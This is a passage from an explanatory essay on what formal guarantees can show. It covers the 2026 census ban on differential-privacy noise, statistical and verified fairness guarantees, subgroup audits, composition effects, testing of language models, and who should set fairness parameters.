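America First Legal, a law group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought a second case in September 2025. According to Columbia Gorge News, the group alleged that differential privacy, together with the bureau's method of estimating missing residents of group quarters, had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. The noise added for differential privacy cannot have changed Florida's seat count, because seats depend on the state totals, which the bureau published without noise.

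A three-judge court dismissed the case in February 2026 because it came too late, and dismissed a revised complaint in July for lack of standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* (2026), the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal, and its statement of the questions mentions the estimates and the delay but not differential privacy. The Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) lists the case for the justices' conference of November 13 and showed no ruling by late November. Neither lawsuit has produced a decision on whether the noise was lawful.

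### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order, DAO 216-26, that forbids two agencies it oversees, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product they release. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes "coarsening" the preferred method, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

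The Census Bureau can't simply return to swapping, its 2010 method, because its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping as noise infusion. The

 document also counts synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, as noise infusion.

The government's main reasons are accuracy and trust. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that George Cook, the bureau's acting director, told a conference session that the order meant the bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Another argument at the session was that users can see when an agency has grouped or withheld figures, whereas noise is harder to notice.

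A reader's comment below Dwork's post illustrates that last point. The 2020 tables list 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York. The reader doubts they exist but cannot tell whether the figure comes from noise, mistaken answers or real people.

Some supporters of the order also have a different purpose. The Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, complained that under differential privacy, even with a citizenship question, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Dwork and her co-authors quote this complaint and reply that the law requires the bureau to hide individuals' status. They consider the order political and predict that it will lead to less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection or both. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order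 "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) makes the same prediction and adds that even some critics of the 2020 method oppose the order.

Dwork and her co-authors overstate the risk when they say that without noise, simple arithmetic destroys confidentiality. The beer example works because the totals are exact. If the agency rounded each total to the nearest 5, the same calculation would give 10 employees for North Bend's brewery, and the true figure could be anything from 7 to 13. Rounding can therefore protect people to some extent, but an attacker can narrow the range by combining more tables, and rounding has no running total like ε to show when the agency has published too much.

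The line between coarsening and noise is also less clear than the order suggests. According to Hart, the bureau may still use probabilistic rounding with approval for each product, but not in the 2030 census. Such rounding might turn a count of 12 into 10 with 60% probability and into 15 with 40% probability, so it changes the published figure at random, as noise does.

### Effects on published data and the 2030 census

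The first visible effect was a delay to results from the American Community Survey, which collects annual data on topics such as income, housing and health insurance. In August 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) had no release date for the latest one-year results because it was still assessing the order. More than 100 organisations asked the commerce secretary to postpone the order, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026).

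The survey's first results under the new policy came out on October 29. They are a weak test of the order's effect on local data because they exclude small places. The Census Bureau (2026) publishes the main one-year estimates only for areas with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set for those with at least 20,000. The five-year estimates, which cover much smaller areas, are more likely to show a loss of detail. The Census Bureau (2026) said on December 4 that it was working to release the next set in January 2027. It expects the survey to comply fully with the order only in 2029.

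Among the bureau's other products, the Quarterly Financial Report will go back to withholding sensitive figures, and the counts of local businesses need a new method of protection, which the bureau is looking for. A set of employment statistics will keep its noise for now, because about a dozen states supplied their data on the condition that the bureau add it. Census leaders said at the conference that the order would not end any product, but Michael Hawes, the bureau official who chaired the session, also said, "There will be consequences." If the bureau must keep the same level of protection without using noise, it has to publish less detail. In Kansas, for instance, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the data users' association worries that even county figures may be hard to publish there.

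The order also overturned plans for the 2030 census. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group compared ten methods, including rounding, swapping and withholding figures. The group chose noise with a formal guarantee for block populations, and the bureau decided to keep state totals exact, as in 2020. The page now carries a notice that the plan is out of date. The bureau intends to release trial data in mid-2027, based on other methods. Abowd told NPR that the bureau would have to redesign the redistricting data completely, and that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable.

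In a separate proposal, the Trump administration seeks to leave noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 census and remove the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. The Census Project's *The Latest* reports that the public filed nearly 150,000 comments and that six former census directors opposed the rule. If the rule takes effect, the bureau will have fewer answers to protect, but researchers will lose the data they need to detect an undercount of minorities.

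### Which arguments a proof about ε could settle

People on both sides have mixed factual, practical and evaluative claims, and a proof about ε helps with each to a different extent.

| Kind of question | A claim in the dispute | What a proof about ε can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: how easily can people be identified? | Outsiders can work out people's answers from detailed tables | A limit on what the tables can add to an attacker's knowledge |
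| Practical: how accurate are small-area counts? | Noise makes the figures for small towns useless | The size of the noise before the program adjusts the counts |
| Evaluative: what is owed to respondents, voters and researchers? | The bureau should put accuracy first | Nothing about which interest should come first |

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough questions about a dataset can reconstruct nearly all of it. Therefore, no method can provide unlimited detail with high accuracy and still protect privacy.

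A simple example proves that ordinary rounding does not satisfy differential privacy at any finite ε. Suppose an attacker knows that a group in some town has either 12 or 13 members, depending on whether one particular resident belongs to it. If the bureau rounds to the nearest 5, it publishes 10 for a group of 12 and 15 for a group of 13, so the attacker learns for certain whether the resident belongs. Few real attackers know so much, and the proof does not show how often they would succeed. For the noisy tables, differential privacy would limit attackers' success enough at ε = 0.1 to make experiments unnecessary, but the limit at 17.14 is too loose. The bureau therefore still needs experiments like the one on the 2010 data, with a control group.

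A proof can show that at ε = 1, noise would change a single count by about 1 person on average. Rounding to the nearest 10 changes it by 2.5. But a census publishes many counts about each person and has to divide its ε among them, so this comparison doesn't show that noise is more accurate for a whole set of tables. The adjustments also create errors that depend on the data, which researchers have to measure by running the system. Whether the remaining errors matter depends on the use, since an error of 20 people may be acceptable for drawing a district boundary but would mislead a village planning a school.

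Even if everyone agreed on the risks and errors, they would still have to decide how to weigh privacy against accuracy. Respondents were required to answer, and the bureau promised them confidentiality. Voters have an interest in districts of equal size, and researchers in detailed figures about small communities. Some people may think an attacker who learns a person's race has done little harm, while others will regard any such disclosure as a broken promise.

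Groups also have interests that no value of ε reflects well. In 1942 the bureau gave the US Army counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which helped the Army round them up. Noise designed to hide one person would hardly have changed the counts for neighbourhoods where many of them lived.

Hawes called finding the right balance "inherently a policy decision", which is correct for the choice of ε. The data users' association accepts that accuracy is a legitimate priority but objects that the order restricts the method. A government that wanted more accurate tables could instead have raised ε again. If noise gives a particular table smaller errors and better protection than rounding does, people who care only about accuracy and people who care only about privacy should both prefer noise.

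Another commenter on Dwork's post suggests offering the government a much higher ε, public code and exact counts wherever the Constitution requires them. The commenter argues that if officials refused, their objection was never about accuracy. That may be so, but they could still honestly object that a government should not publish figures it has deliberately altered. Reporting 12 people as "14" is false in a way that "about 10" is not. This objection is weaker when the bureau publishes the likely size of the error beside the figure, as it has long done for its surveys.

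## What a formal guarantee about a value covers

The differential privacy guarantee for the 2020 census was true, but it left out the exact state totals, and at the bureau's setting it promised little. Guarantees about fairness can also be true and achieve little. Most of them have roughly this form:

Under assumptions A, with probability at least 1 − δ, system M has property P at setting θ for population D.

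Suppose a lender's model flags applicants as likely to default. The lender announces, "If our test cases are a random sample, we are 95% confident that the model's false positive rates for men and women differ by at most 5 percentage points among this year's applicants." Even if the announcement is correct, the lending could still be unfair, and each part of the announcement leaves open a different way for that to happen.

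| Part | In the lender's claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions A | The test cases are a random sample | The lender knows who repaid only among people it accepted, so the sample leaves out everyone it refused |
| Probability 1 − δ | 95% | This sample happens to be one of the misleading ones |
| System M | The model | Staff overrule the model's flags more often for men than for women |
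| Property P | A small gap in false positive rates between men and women | The model wrongly flags most disabled applicants of both sexes |
| Setting θ | 5 points | The rates are 1% for men and 6% for women, so women who would repay are six times as likely to be flagged |
| Population D | This year's applicants | Many women no longer apply, because the lender used to refuse them |

The probability is easy to misread. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write this kind of guarantee as

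Pr(g(a(T)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here T is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(T) is the model it returns. The function g measures bad behaviour and is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. For the lender, g could be the true gap in false positive rates minus 0.05. Only the data are random in this formula. If δ is 0.05 and the lender could train models on many separate training sets, at most about 5% of the models would break the limit. δ bounds this rate across training sets, since any particular model either breaks the limit or doesn't.

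A second probability can appear inside g. A hospital might want 95% confidence that its model wrongly classifies a tumour as benign in at most 0.1% of cases. The probability inside g is the error rate across patients, which is limited to 0.1%, while the 95% is measured across the training sets the algorithm could have received.

Each constraint also has its own δ. A model that must satisfy 20 constraints, each with 95% confidence, may well break one of them. The designer could set each δ to 0.25% to have 95% confidence that the model satisfies all 20.

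### How many people a guarantee needs

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds how far a rate measured on a random sample is likely to be from the true rate. With n people in the sample, the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), whatever the true rate is.

Suppose a designer wants to estimate the gap between two groups' false positive rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

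1. If each group's rate is within 2.5 points of the truth, the gap is within 5 points.
2. The total risk of failure is 5%, so each of the two estimates can have a risk of 2.5%.
3. The designer therefore needs 2e^(−2n × 0.025²) ≤ 0.025, which gives n ≥ ln(80)/0.00125, or 3,506.

These 3,506 people in each group must all lack the property, because a false positive rate is calculated only from people who lack it. If half of a group lacks the property, the designer needs about 7,000 of its members. If that group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample needs about 350,000 applicants.

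| Goal | People without the property needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Within 5 points, 95% confidence | 3,506 |
| Within 5 points, 99% confidence | 4,794 |
| Within 2.5 points, 95% confidence | 14,023 |
| Within 1 point, 95% confidence | 87,641 |

Increasing precision enlarges the required sample much more than increasing confidence does. Estimating the gap to within 5 points also doesn't show that it is at most 5 points, because if the measured gap is 3 points, the true one could be 8. To certify a limit of 5, the designer would have to shrink the margin to 2 points, which takes about 21,900 people in each group.

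This calculation is cautious. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap itself, rather than to each rate separately, lowers the requirement from 3,506 to 1,476. The usual normal approximation lowers it to at most 769, and to about 280 if both rates are near 10%, but the confidence level is then only approximate.

The Broward County data include 1,795 Black and 1,488 White defendants who did not reoffend. The measured gap in their false positive rates is 21.4 points, with a margin of error of 4.8 points by the direct method. If these defendants can be treated as a random sample of similar people, the true gap is at least 16.6 points with 95% confidence. A dataset that is large enough to reveal a large gap can still be too small to certify that a gap is small. Amsterdam had fewer than 1,700 past cases that did not need investigation, too few for either of the Hoeffding methods to estimate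 a gap between two groups to within 5 points.

### Training that can refuse to return a model

Thomas and colleagues build the test into the training. In one version, the algorithm uses 20% of the data to choose a candidate model that seems accurate and likely to pass the test. It then uses the other 80% to calculate an upper limit on the bad behaviour. If that limit is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

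The two sets of data have to be separate, because a candidate chosen to look good on the test data could pass by luck. For the same reason, a designer can't keep adjusting a failed model and retesting it on the same data. If each unfair model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes could be as high as 100%.

The researchers tried their method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods predicted grades too high for men and too low for women. The researchers required the average errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence, and their models met this requirement. In a second experiment, they predicted whether students' grades would average above 3.0, applying five definitions of fairness in turn. Their algorithm reliably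 enforced all five without much loss of accuracy, while two earlier fairness methods each violated at least one.

These results are good evidence that the guarantee can work with realistic amounts of data. But the first constraint covers only averages. If a model predicted grades half a point too high for half of the women and half a point too low for the rest, the average error for women would be zero. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address behaviour the user never considered.

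Refusing to return a model is useful only if there is something else to use. The institution will usually keep its existing method, which may be worse than the rejected model. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every constraint, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that an algorithm is useful.

### Program verification

Program verification proves properties of the code, without a sample. Suppose an admissions program raises an applicant's chance by 0.1 percentage points for each extra point on a test. A verifier can prove that any two applicants whose scores differ by 10 points have chances at most 1 percentage point apart. The proof covers every possible pair of applicants, including people who have not applied yet, and needs no δ. Verification suits conditions on individuals, such as the rule that similar people should receive similar treatment.

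Error rates are harder to verify because they depend on who applies as well as on the code, so the verifier needs a mathematical model of the population. Suppose a program flags everyone who moved house in the past two years, and in the model this includes 20% of the innocent people in group A and 15% of those in group B. The verifier can prove that the gap in false positive rates is exactly 5 percentage points. That proof is correct for the modeled population, but if the real shares are 40% and 20%, the real gap is 20 points.

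### Auditing many subgroups

Parity between broad groups can hide unfairness within them, as in the earlier example of a model that selects only black men and white women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that models often pass fairness tests for broad groups but fail them for combinations of those groups after common corrections, including reweighting, which Amsterdam used.

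An auditor can check more groups, and with 18 yes-or-no attributes can define 262,144 of them by choosing which attributes members must have. By Hoeffding's inequality, 12,933 people without the property in each group are enough to estimate every group's false positive rate to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. That is less than four times the number needed in each group when there are only two. But many of the groups have far fewer members than that, so the auditor has to report wide margins of error for them or leave them out.

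The other obstacle is computing time. With 40 attributes there are more than a trillion groups, too many to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group is essentially as hard as predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone, which is a well-known learning problem. If a rule based on race, sex and age can predict whom the model flags, that rule picks out a group that the model flags unusually often or rarely. Computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve this learning problem in every case, although ordinary machine-learning methods often do well on real data.

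Kearns and colleagues also turn the audit into a training method. One program proposes a model, another searches for the group that the model treats worst, and the first then revises the model. Kearns and colleagues prove that a version of this process reaches nearly the best model that satisfies their condition, provided both programs always succeed in their searches.

That proviso matters when an audit finds nothing. If the search finds a badly treated group, anyone with the data can confirm it by counting, but if it finds none, either no such group exists or the search missed it. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) removes the proviso for a restricted version of the problem, with an audit that is provably fast and correct. It also proves strong limits on extending the method to richer families of groups.

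*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for auditing a model's fairness across a chosen list of groups. The auditor needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for people outside the training data. The method repeatedly draws new samples from these records and measures how far the groups' results differ from the original ones. It uses the largest differences to set margins of error that hold for all the groups at once, with wider margins for smaller groups. The margins are accurate for large samples but only approximate for small ones.

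Cherian and Candès applied a related method to COMPAS, using 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, and allowed an expected 10% of the groups they named to be mistakes. To certify that a group's treatment is acceptable, they use a stricter standard that requires all the bounds to hold together with, say, 95% confidence, because they think a false accusation of unfairness does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. That is plausible for a court deciding whether to investigate a tool, but a company that loses a contract over a false accusation might disagree.

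Another approach calibrates the scores for many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that for any collection of large groups, a model only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups can produce scores that are approximately calibrated for every group, but this guarantee doesn't cover small groups.

All these audits require data on who belongs to each group. This is one way fairness and privacy can conflict, a problem Datta and colleagues discuss more generally. A city that wants to show it treats disabled residents fairly has to record who is disabled, and some residents would rather keep that private.

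### A changed population

A test on past applicants supports a claim about future applicants only if the two sets of applicants are similar. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of innocent people who have lived at the same address for years and 30% of those who recently moved. If 20% of the innocent people in each group recently moved, both groups have a false positive rate of 10%. Then a housing shortage raises the share of recent movers among innocent people in group A to 50%. With the same model, group A's false positive rate rises to 17.5% while group B's stays at 10%, a gap of 7.5 points.

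A different population was also one likely reason Amsterdam's model disappointed in its pilot. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of research on fairness over time, lists economic trends and changes in who applies as causes of population shifts, and concludes that fairness needs continual maintenance. Cherian and Candès extend their audit to certain shifts that the auditor specifies in advance. An auditor who had thought of housing could have found the weakness before the shortage, but no audit covers every possible change.

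### Fair systems that combine unfairly

A guarantee about one system may also fail when other systems are involved. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study advertisers who compete for one space on a web page. Suppose a mother and a man without children are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them a job advertisement with probability 80%. A grocery company bids with probability 60% for the mother and 10% for the man, because the mother is likely to buy more. If the grocery company wins whenever both bid, the mother sees the job advertisement 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and the man sees it 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

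The employer has treated them identically, and the grocery company has a commercial reason to treat them differently. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for almost any two tasks, and any way of deciding who wins when both bid, some decision rules are fair on their own but unfair together.

They also offer a remedy in which the website picks an advertiser at random and lets only that one bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, the mother and the man both see the job advertisement 40% of the time. However, more spaces stay empty, and the mother sees an advertisement 70% of the time instead of 92%.

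Without such a remedy, the employer might notice that too few women see its advertisement and respond by bidding more for them. That could equalise the rates at which men and women see it by reaching more women without children, while the grocery company still outbids the employer for mothers. An audit of subgroups might not reveal this, because employers often don't know who is a parent and may not be allowed to ask.

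Combining decisions can break parity between groups even when nobody is worse off. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, described here in terms of college places, half of group A has a 100% chance at each college and the other half has 50%, while everyone in group B has 75%. Each college admits 75% of both groups. If everyone applies to two colleges, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B get at least one place. The individual chances are now closer together, so Dwork and Ilvento regard the lost parity as a misleading signal. But members of group A are twice as likely as members of group B to end up with no place, and someone who cares most about that could reasonably see the result as unfair.

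Differential privacy guarantees are easier to combine than fairness guarantees, because adding the values of ε gives a limit on the total privacy loss for any number of releases. Fairness has no comparable general rule, so someone has to analyse or test each combination.

### Later effects on borrowers

A constraint that holds exactly may still not help the people it is meant to protect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a bank applies a fairness constraint. In the paper's simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repayment, it will lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.

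In an invented group of 100 people with those numbers, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 30 have a 50% chance, and the other 40 have a lower chance.

| Who receives a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| The 10 people with a 90% chance | +5.25 |
| Also the 20 people with a 70% chance | +6.75 |
| Also the 30 people with a 50% chance | −4.50 |

A profit-seeking bank would choose the first row. Some extra lending would help the group. But suppose the bank accepts 60% of a much larger group and has to accept the same share of each. It would lose little money by accepting 60% of the smaller group too, but that group's average score would fall.

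Liu and colleagues found this pattern using the distribution of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Requiring equal rates only among people who would repay did not lower it, and had about the same effect as no constraint. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, neither constraint lowered the average.

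This is a strong argument against assuming that a fairness constraint helps a disadvantaged group, but a weaker one against using such constraints. If a bank underestimates how many members of the group would repay, lending to more of them is more likely to help. In the model, a refusal also has no effect on a person's score, and the score measures how well the person is doing. But a family that borrows to avoid eviction may be better off even if its credit score falls.

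A designer who cares most about the later effect can constrain it directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores while limiting the bank's loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) makes the later effect part of the constraint g, so the guarantee covers what happens to people after the decision. Such a guarantee needs data on how earlier decisions turned out. A bank may have this data within two years, but a school could wait decades to learn how its admissions affected people's careers.

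### What can be proved about language models

The available proofs about large language models mainly cover how developers train them and the software around them. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is a theorem about its training procedure, and it holds whatever the model writes.

Suppose a company removes applicants' names from job applications before a language model assesses them. If two applications differ only in the name, the model receives the same text for both, so a verifier can prove, without analysing the model, that the name has no effect on the assessment. The proof doesn't cover other clues, such as membership of a women's chess club.

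Proving that a model never gives unfair career advice is much harder. The proof would need a formula that identifies unfair advice in any conversation, and nobody has one. Even when a property is easy to define, there are too many possible prompts to test them all. Verification tools can check whole sets of inputs at once, but they have worked mainly on much smaller networks.

Developers therefore rely on tests, which can support a statistical guarantee. If reviewers check the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find none unfair, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such requests get an unfair answer. This assumes that the reviewers recognise unfair answers and that future requests are similar. People trying to make a model misbehave do not choose their requests at random, and they can try again. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of working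 at least once in 50 independent attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of such attacks' success rates are unsound for reasons like these. The measured rate depends on the definition of success, the set of prompts, the number of attempts, and the person or program that judges the answers. A model that fails on 5% of one test may therefore be safer than one that fails on 2% of another.

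### The case for guarantees

A limited guarantee is still better than an unsupported assurance, partly because it helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Under Thomas and colleagues' approach, the algorithm's designer has to make sure it respects whatever constraint the user chooses. If the models break their constraints more often than δ allows, either the algorithm is faulty or the data did not meet its assumptions. If a model obeys its constraint and people still suffer, whoever chose the constraint has to defend it.

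A precise claim can also be proved false. Suppose a vendor says its false positive rates differ by at most 5 points, and an outside auditor with records of 1,500 innocent people in each group measures a gap of 12. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the vendor's claim is almost certainly false. Privacy guarantees can be checked similarly. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether someone's record is in the data at most about 52.5% of the time. If attackers guess correctly 70% of the time over many trials, the software has a bug.

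The most useful effect may be on arguments about values. Thomas and colleagues consider a user who wants a model to give men and women the same average prediction and the same average error, although their actual averages differ. No model can do both, so with high probability the algorithm will return "No Solution Found". The user then has to choose one instead of believing that the system provides both.

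The main risk is that designers choose a property because they can prove it. Fish and Stark suggest that a formal model of a value should bear a reasonable relation to that value and serve a purpose that supports it. No proof about the model can establish either condition, so anyone who publishes a guarantee should argue for both separately.

### Wording a claim

Most of these problems get worse when a company shortens a theorem to a single word such as "fair". The company could replace each claim on the left below with the one on the right, if the designers had done the work described there.

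| Common claim | A claim that a proof or test could support |
|---|---|
| "This system is fair." | "If last year's test cases were a random sample of applicants, we are 95% confident that the false positive rates for men and women differed by at most 5 percentage points. We have not checked other groups or this year's applicants." |
| "Your data are private." | "Including your record changed the probability of any result we published by a factor of at most 2.7 (ε = 1). People may still infer things about you from general patterns, and some of our staff can see your record." |
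| "Our audit found no bias." | "We checked 58 combinations of race, sex and age, and found none with a false positive rate clearly more than 5 points above the average. For the smallest groups, we could have missed a large difference." |
| "Our chatbot does not discriminate." | "Reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen requests and found no answers that broke our written rules on discrimination. We are 95% confident that the rate for similar requests is below about 0.1%." |

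The longer claims are harder to read, and few people will know what a false positive rate is. Fish and Stark say that everyone affected by a formal model should be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it, so "ε = 1" is not enough by itself. A lender could tell applicants, "Among people who would have repaid, we turned away about 8 in 100 men and 10 in 100 women." If space is short, "tested for equal error rates between men and women" is still more accurate than "fair", and a disabled applicant will know to ask whether the lender tested anything else.

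## Who should set the parameter, and whether there should be one

No proof or measurement can determine how a fairness parameter should be set, so people disagree about who should set it as well as about the setting itself. For example, a lender that publishes its error rates for men and women shows applicants which formula it chose, but does not explain why the lender should be the one to choose. Some critics doubt that a value such as fairness should be a parameter at all.

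### Candidates for the decision

Designers usually set the parameter by default. They know what the software can do, and they notice choices that others would miss, such as whether to limit a gap as a difference or as a ratio. But they answer to an employer or a client, seldom to the people the system scores. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that technologists have no proper authority to make such choices for a public body. He thinks it is worst when they choose whatever is easiest to build.

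Experts can predict what each setting would do, as the specialists who designed the lung score did with simulations, but that doesn't give them a better claim to say how much each result matters. Members of a profession may also share a view that the public doesn't. In the survey for that score, hospital professionals gave urgency far more weight than the general public did.

Legislators have the authority that experts lack, and voters can remove them from office. But the rules they write tend to be general, and officials applying them can change a setting abruptly, as the Commerce Department did when it banned noise in census tables. Courts have to hear both sides and give reasons, but they decide only the case in front of them, often on grounds such as delay that leave the setting unchanged.

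The people a system affects know things about their needs that nobody else does, and they suffer most from its mistakes. It is less clear who belongs in this group. For a welfare model, it certainly includes applicants, and perhaps also taxpayers and the staff who use the model. The members with time for meetings may not be typical of the group. People can also be consulted without getting to decide. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with its pilot against the advice of its Participation Council.

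A vote or survey gives everyone an equal say, including people who will never encounter the system. This is a weakness when a setting protects a minority. If 90% of voters belong to groups that the model rarely flags by mistake, they can choose a loose tolerance without harming themselves. Narayanan still thinks that democratic politics, which he takes to include public argument as well as elections, is the right place for these disputes. He admits that redistribution is unpopular in the United States, but he thinks advocates of fairness should try to change public opinion instead of bypassing it.

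In practice, the candidates often share the decision. A legislature can tell a city to treat applicants fairly and leave the formula to the city's staff. But much of the disagreement begins only when someone has to choose the formula, because people who agree on a principle often disagree about how to put it into an algorithm. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) make this point in *WeBuildAI*, citing software that Boston planned to use to set school start times. Its developers had tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families, and the city dropped it after protests.

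### An algorithm built by the people who use it

Lee and colleagues wanted affected people to do more than comment on a designer's proposal. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly, though this might mean longer drives.

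Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. There were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant helped to build a model of their own views:

1. The participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and several other factors. A program then found the weight for each factor that best predicted these choices.
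2. The participant wrote a scoring rule directly, by giving points to each factor.
3. The researchers tested both models on 50 new pairs, showed the participant where they disagreed, and asked which one to keep.

Fifteen people finished all three steps. Ten kept the model fitted to their choices and five kept the rule they had written. One staff member had written a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared particular recipients she thought about daily operations and put more weight on travel time. She kept the fitted model. A shelter director kept his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his choices and the fitted model predicted 90%. He believed policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. If the researchers had used only one method, they could have represented either person quite differently.

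For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The Borda rule, a voting method, then gives recipients points for their place in each ranking and puts the one with the most points first. Participants also decided how many votes each group should have, and all but one thought the numbers should differ. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

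Only three members of staff took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each recipient organisation had 3. Suppose a shelter and a pantry are the only suitable recipients, and each vote gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. If the staff all prefer the shelter and everyone else prefers the pantry, the pantry wins by 154 points to 146. If two of the eight recipient organisations side with the staff, the shelter wins by 152 to 148. How votes are divided among the voters can therefore matter as much as how poverty is weighed against distance.

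The people who eat the food had no votes. The researchers explain that these people generally don't know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white.

The researchers tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations from 2018, without using it for live decisions. *WeBuildAI* reports these results:

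| | The staff's actual choices | The participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to the median organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm gave more to poorer areas and spread donations more evenly, without increasing distance. But the comparison doesn't show that participation produced better settings. The staff tended to choose recipients they remembered, and almost any program that kept track of past donations would have helped with that. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations more evenly still. To measure what participation added, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm designed by them alone.

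The evidence about what the participants learned is better. Staff discovered that they had been using different criteria, with some favouring medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers disliked long drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely on this. All participants said the process made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. One volunteer nevertheless trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Her reaction may have been reasonable, so trust is a doubtful measure of whether such a process has worked.

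### Discrimination law as an answer

Some people think this search for a procedure is mostly unnecessary, because discrimination law already determines what fairness requires. Narayanan sees why advocates like the idea, since it lets them present their demands as enforcing existing law, which seems to avoid a political fight.

American law settles some of these questions. Statutes list the protected characteristics, which partly determines the choice of groups. Disparate-treatment law forbids employers, lenders and others to treat people differently because of race or sex, which restricts a model's inputs. Disparate-impact law covers neutral rules that exclude one group more than another without a good enough reason. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, connects these two doctrines to two ideas of equality. *Formal* equality requires decision-makers to judge everyone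 by the same standard. *Substantive* equality requires society to remove the conditions that keep some groups below others, and Green thinks disparate-impact law only partly serves this goal.

Federal guidelines from 1978 set a threshold for hiring tests. Regulators generally treated a test as suspect if one group's pass rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 38% of women pass, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold. The rule compares only pass rates, so a test that passed 50% of men and 45% of women would satisfy it even if it wrongly rejected many more qualified women than qualified men. An employer whose test fell below the threshold could still defend it by showing that it was necessary for the job.

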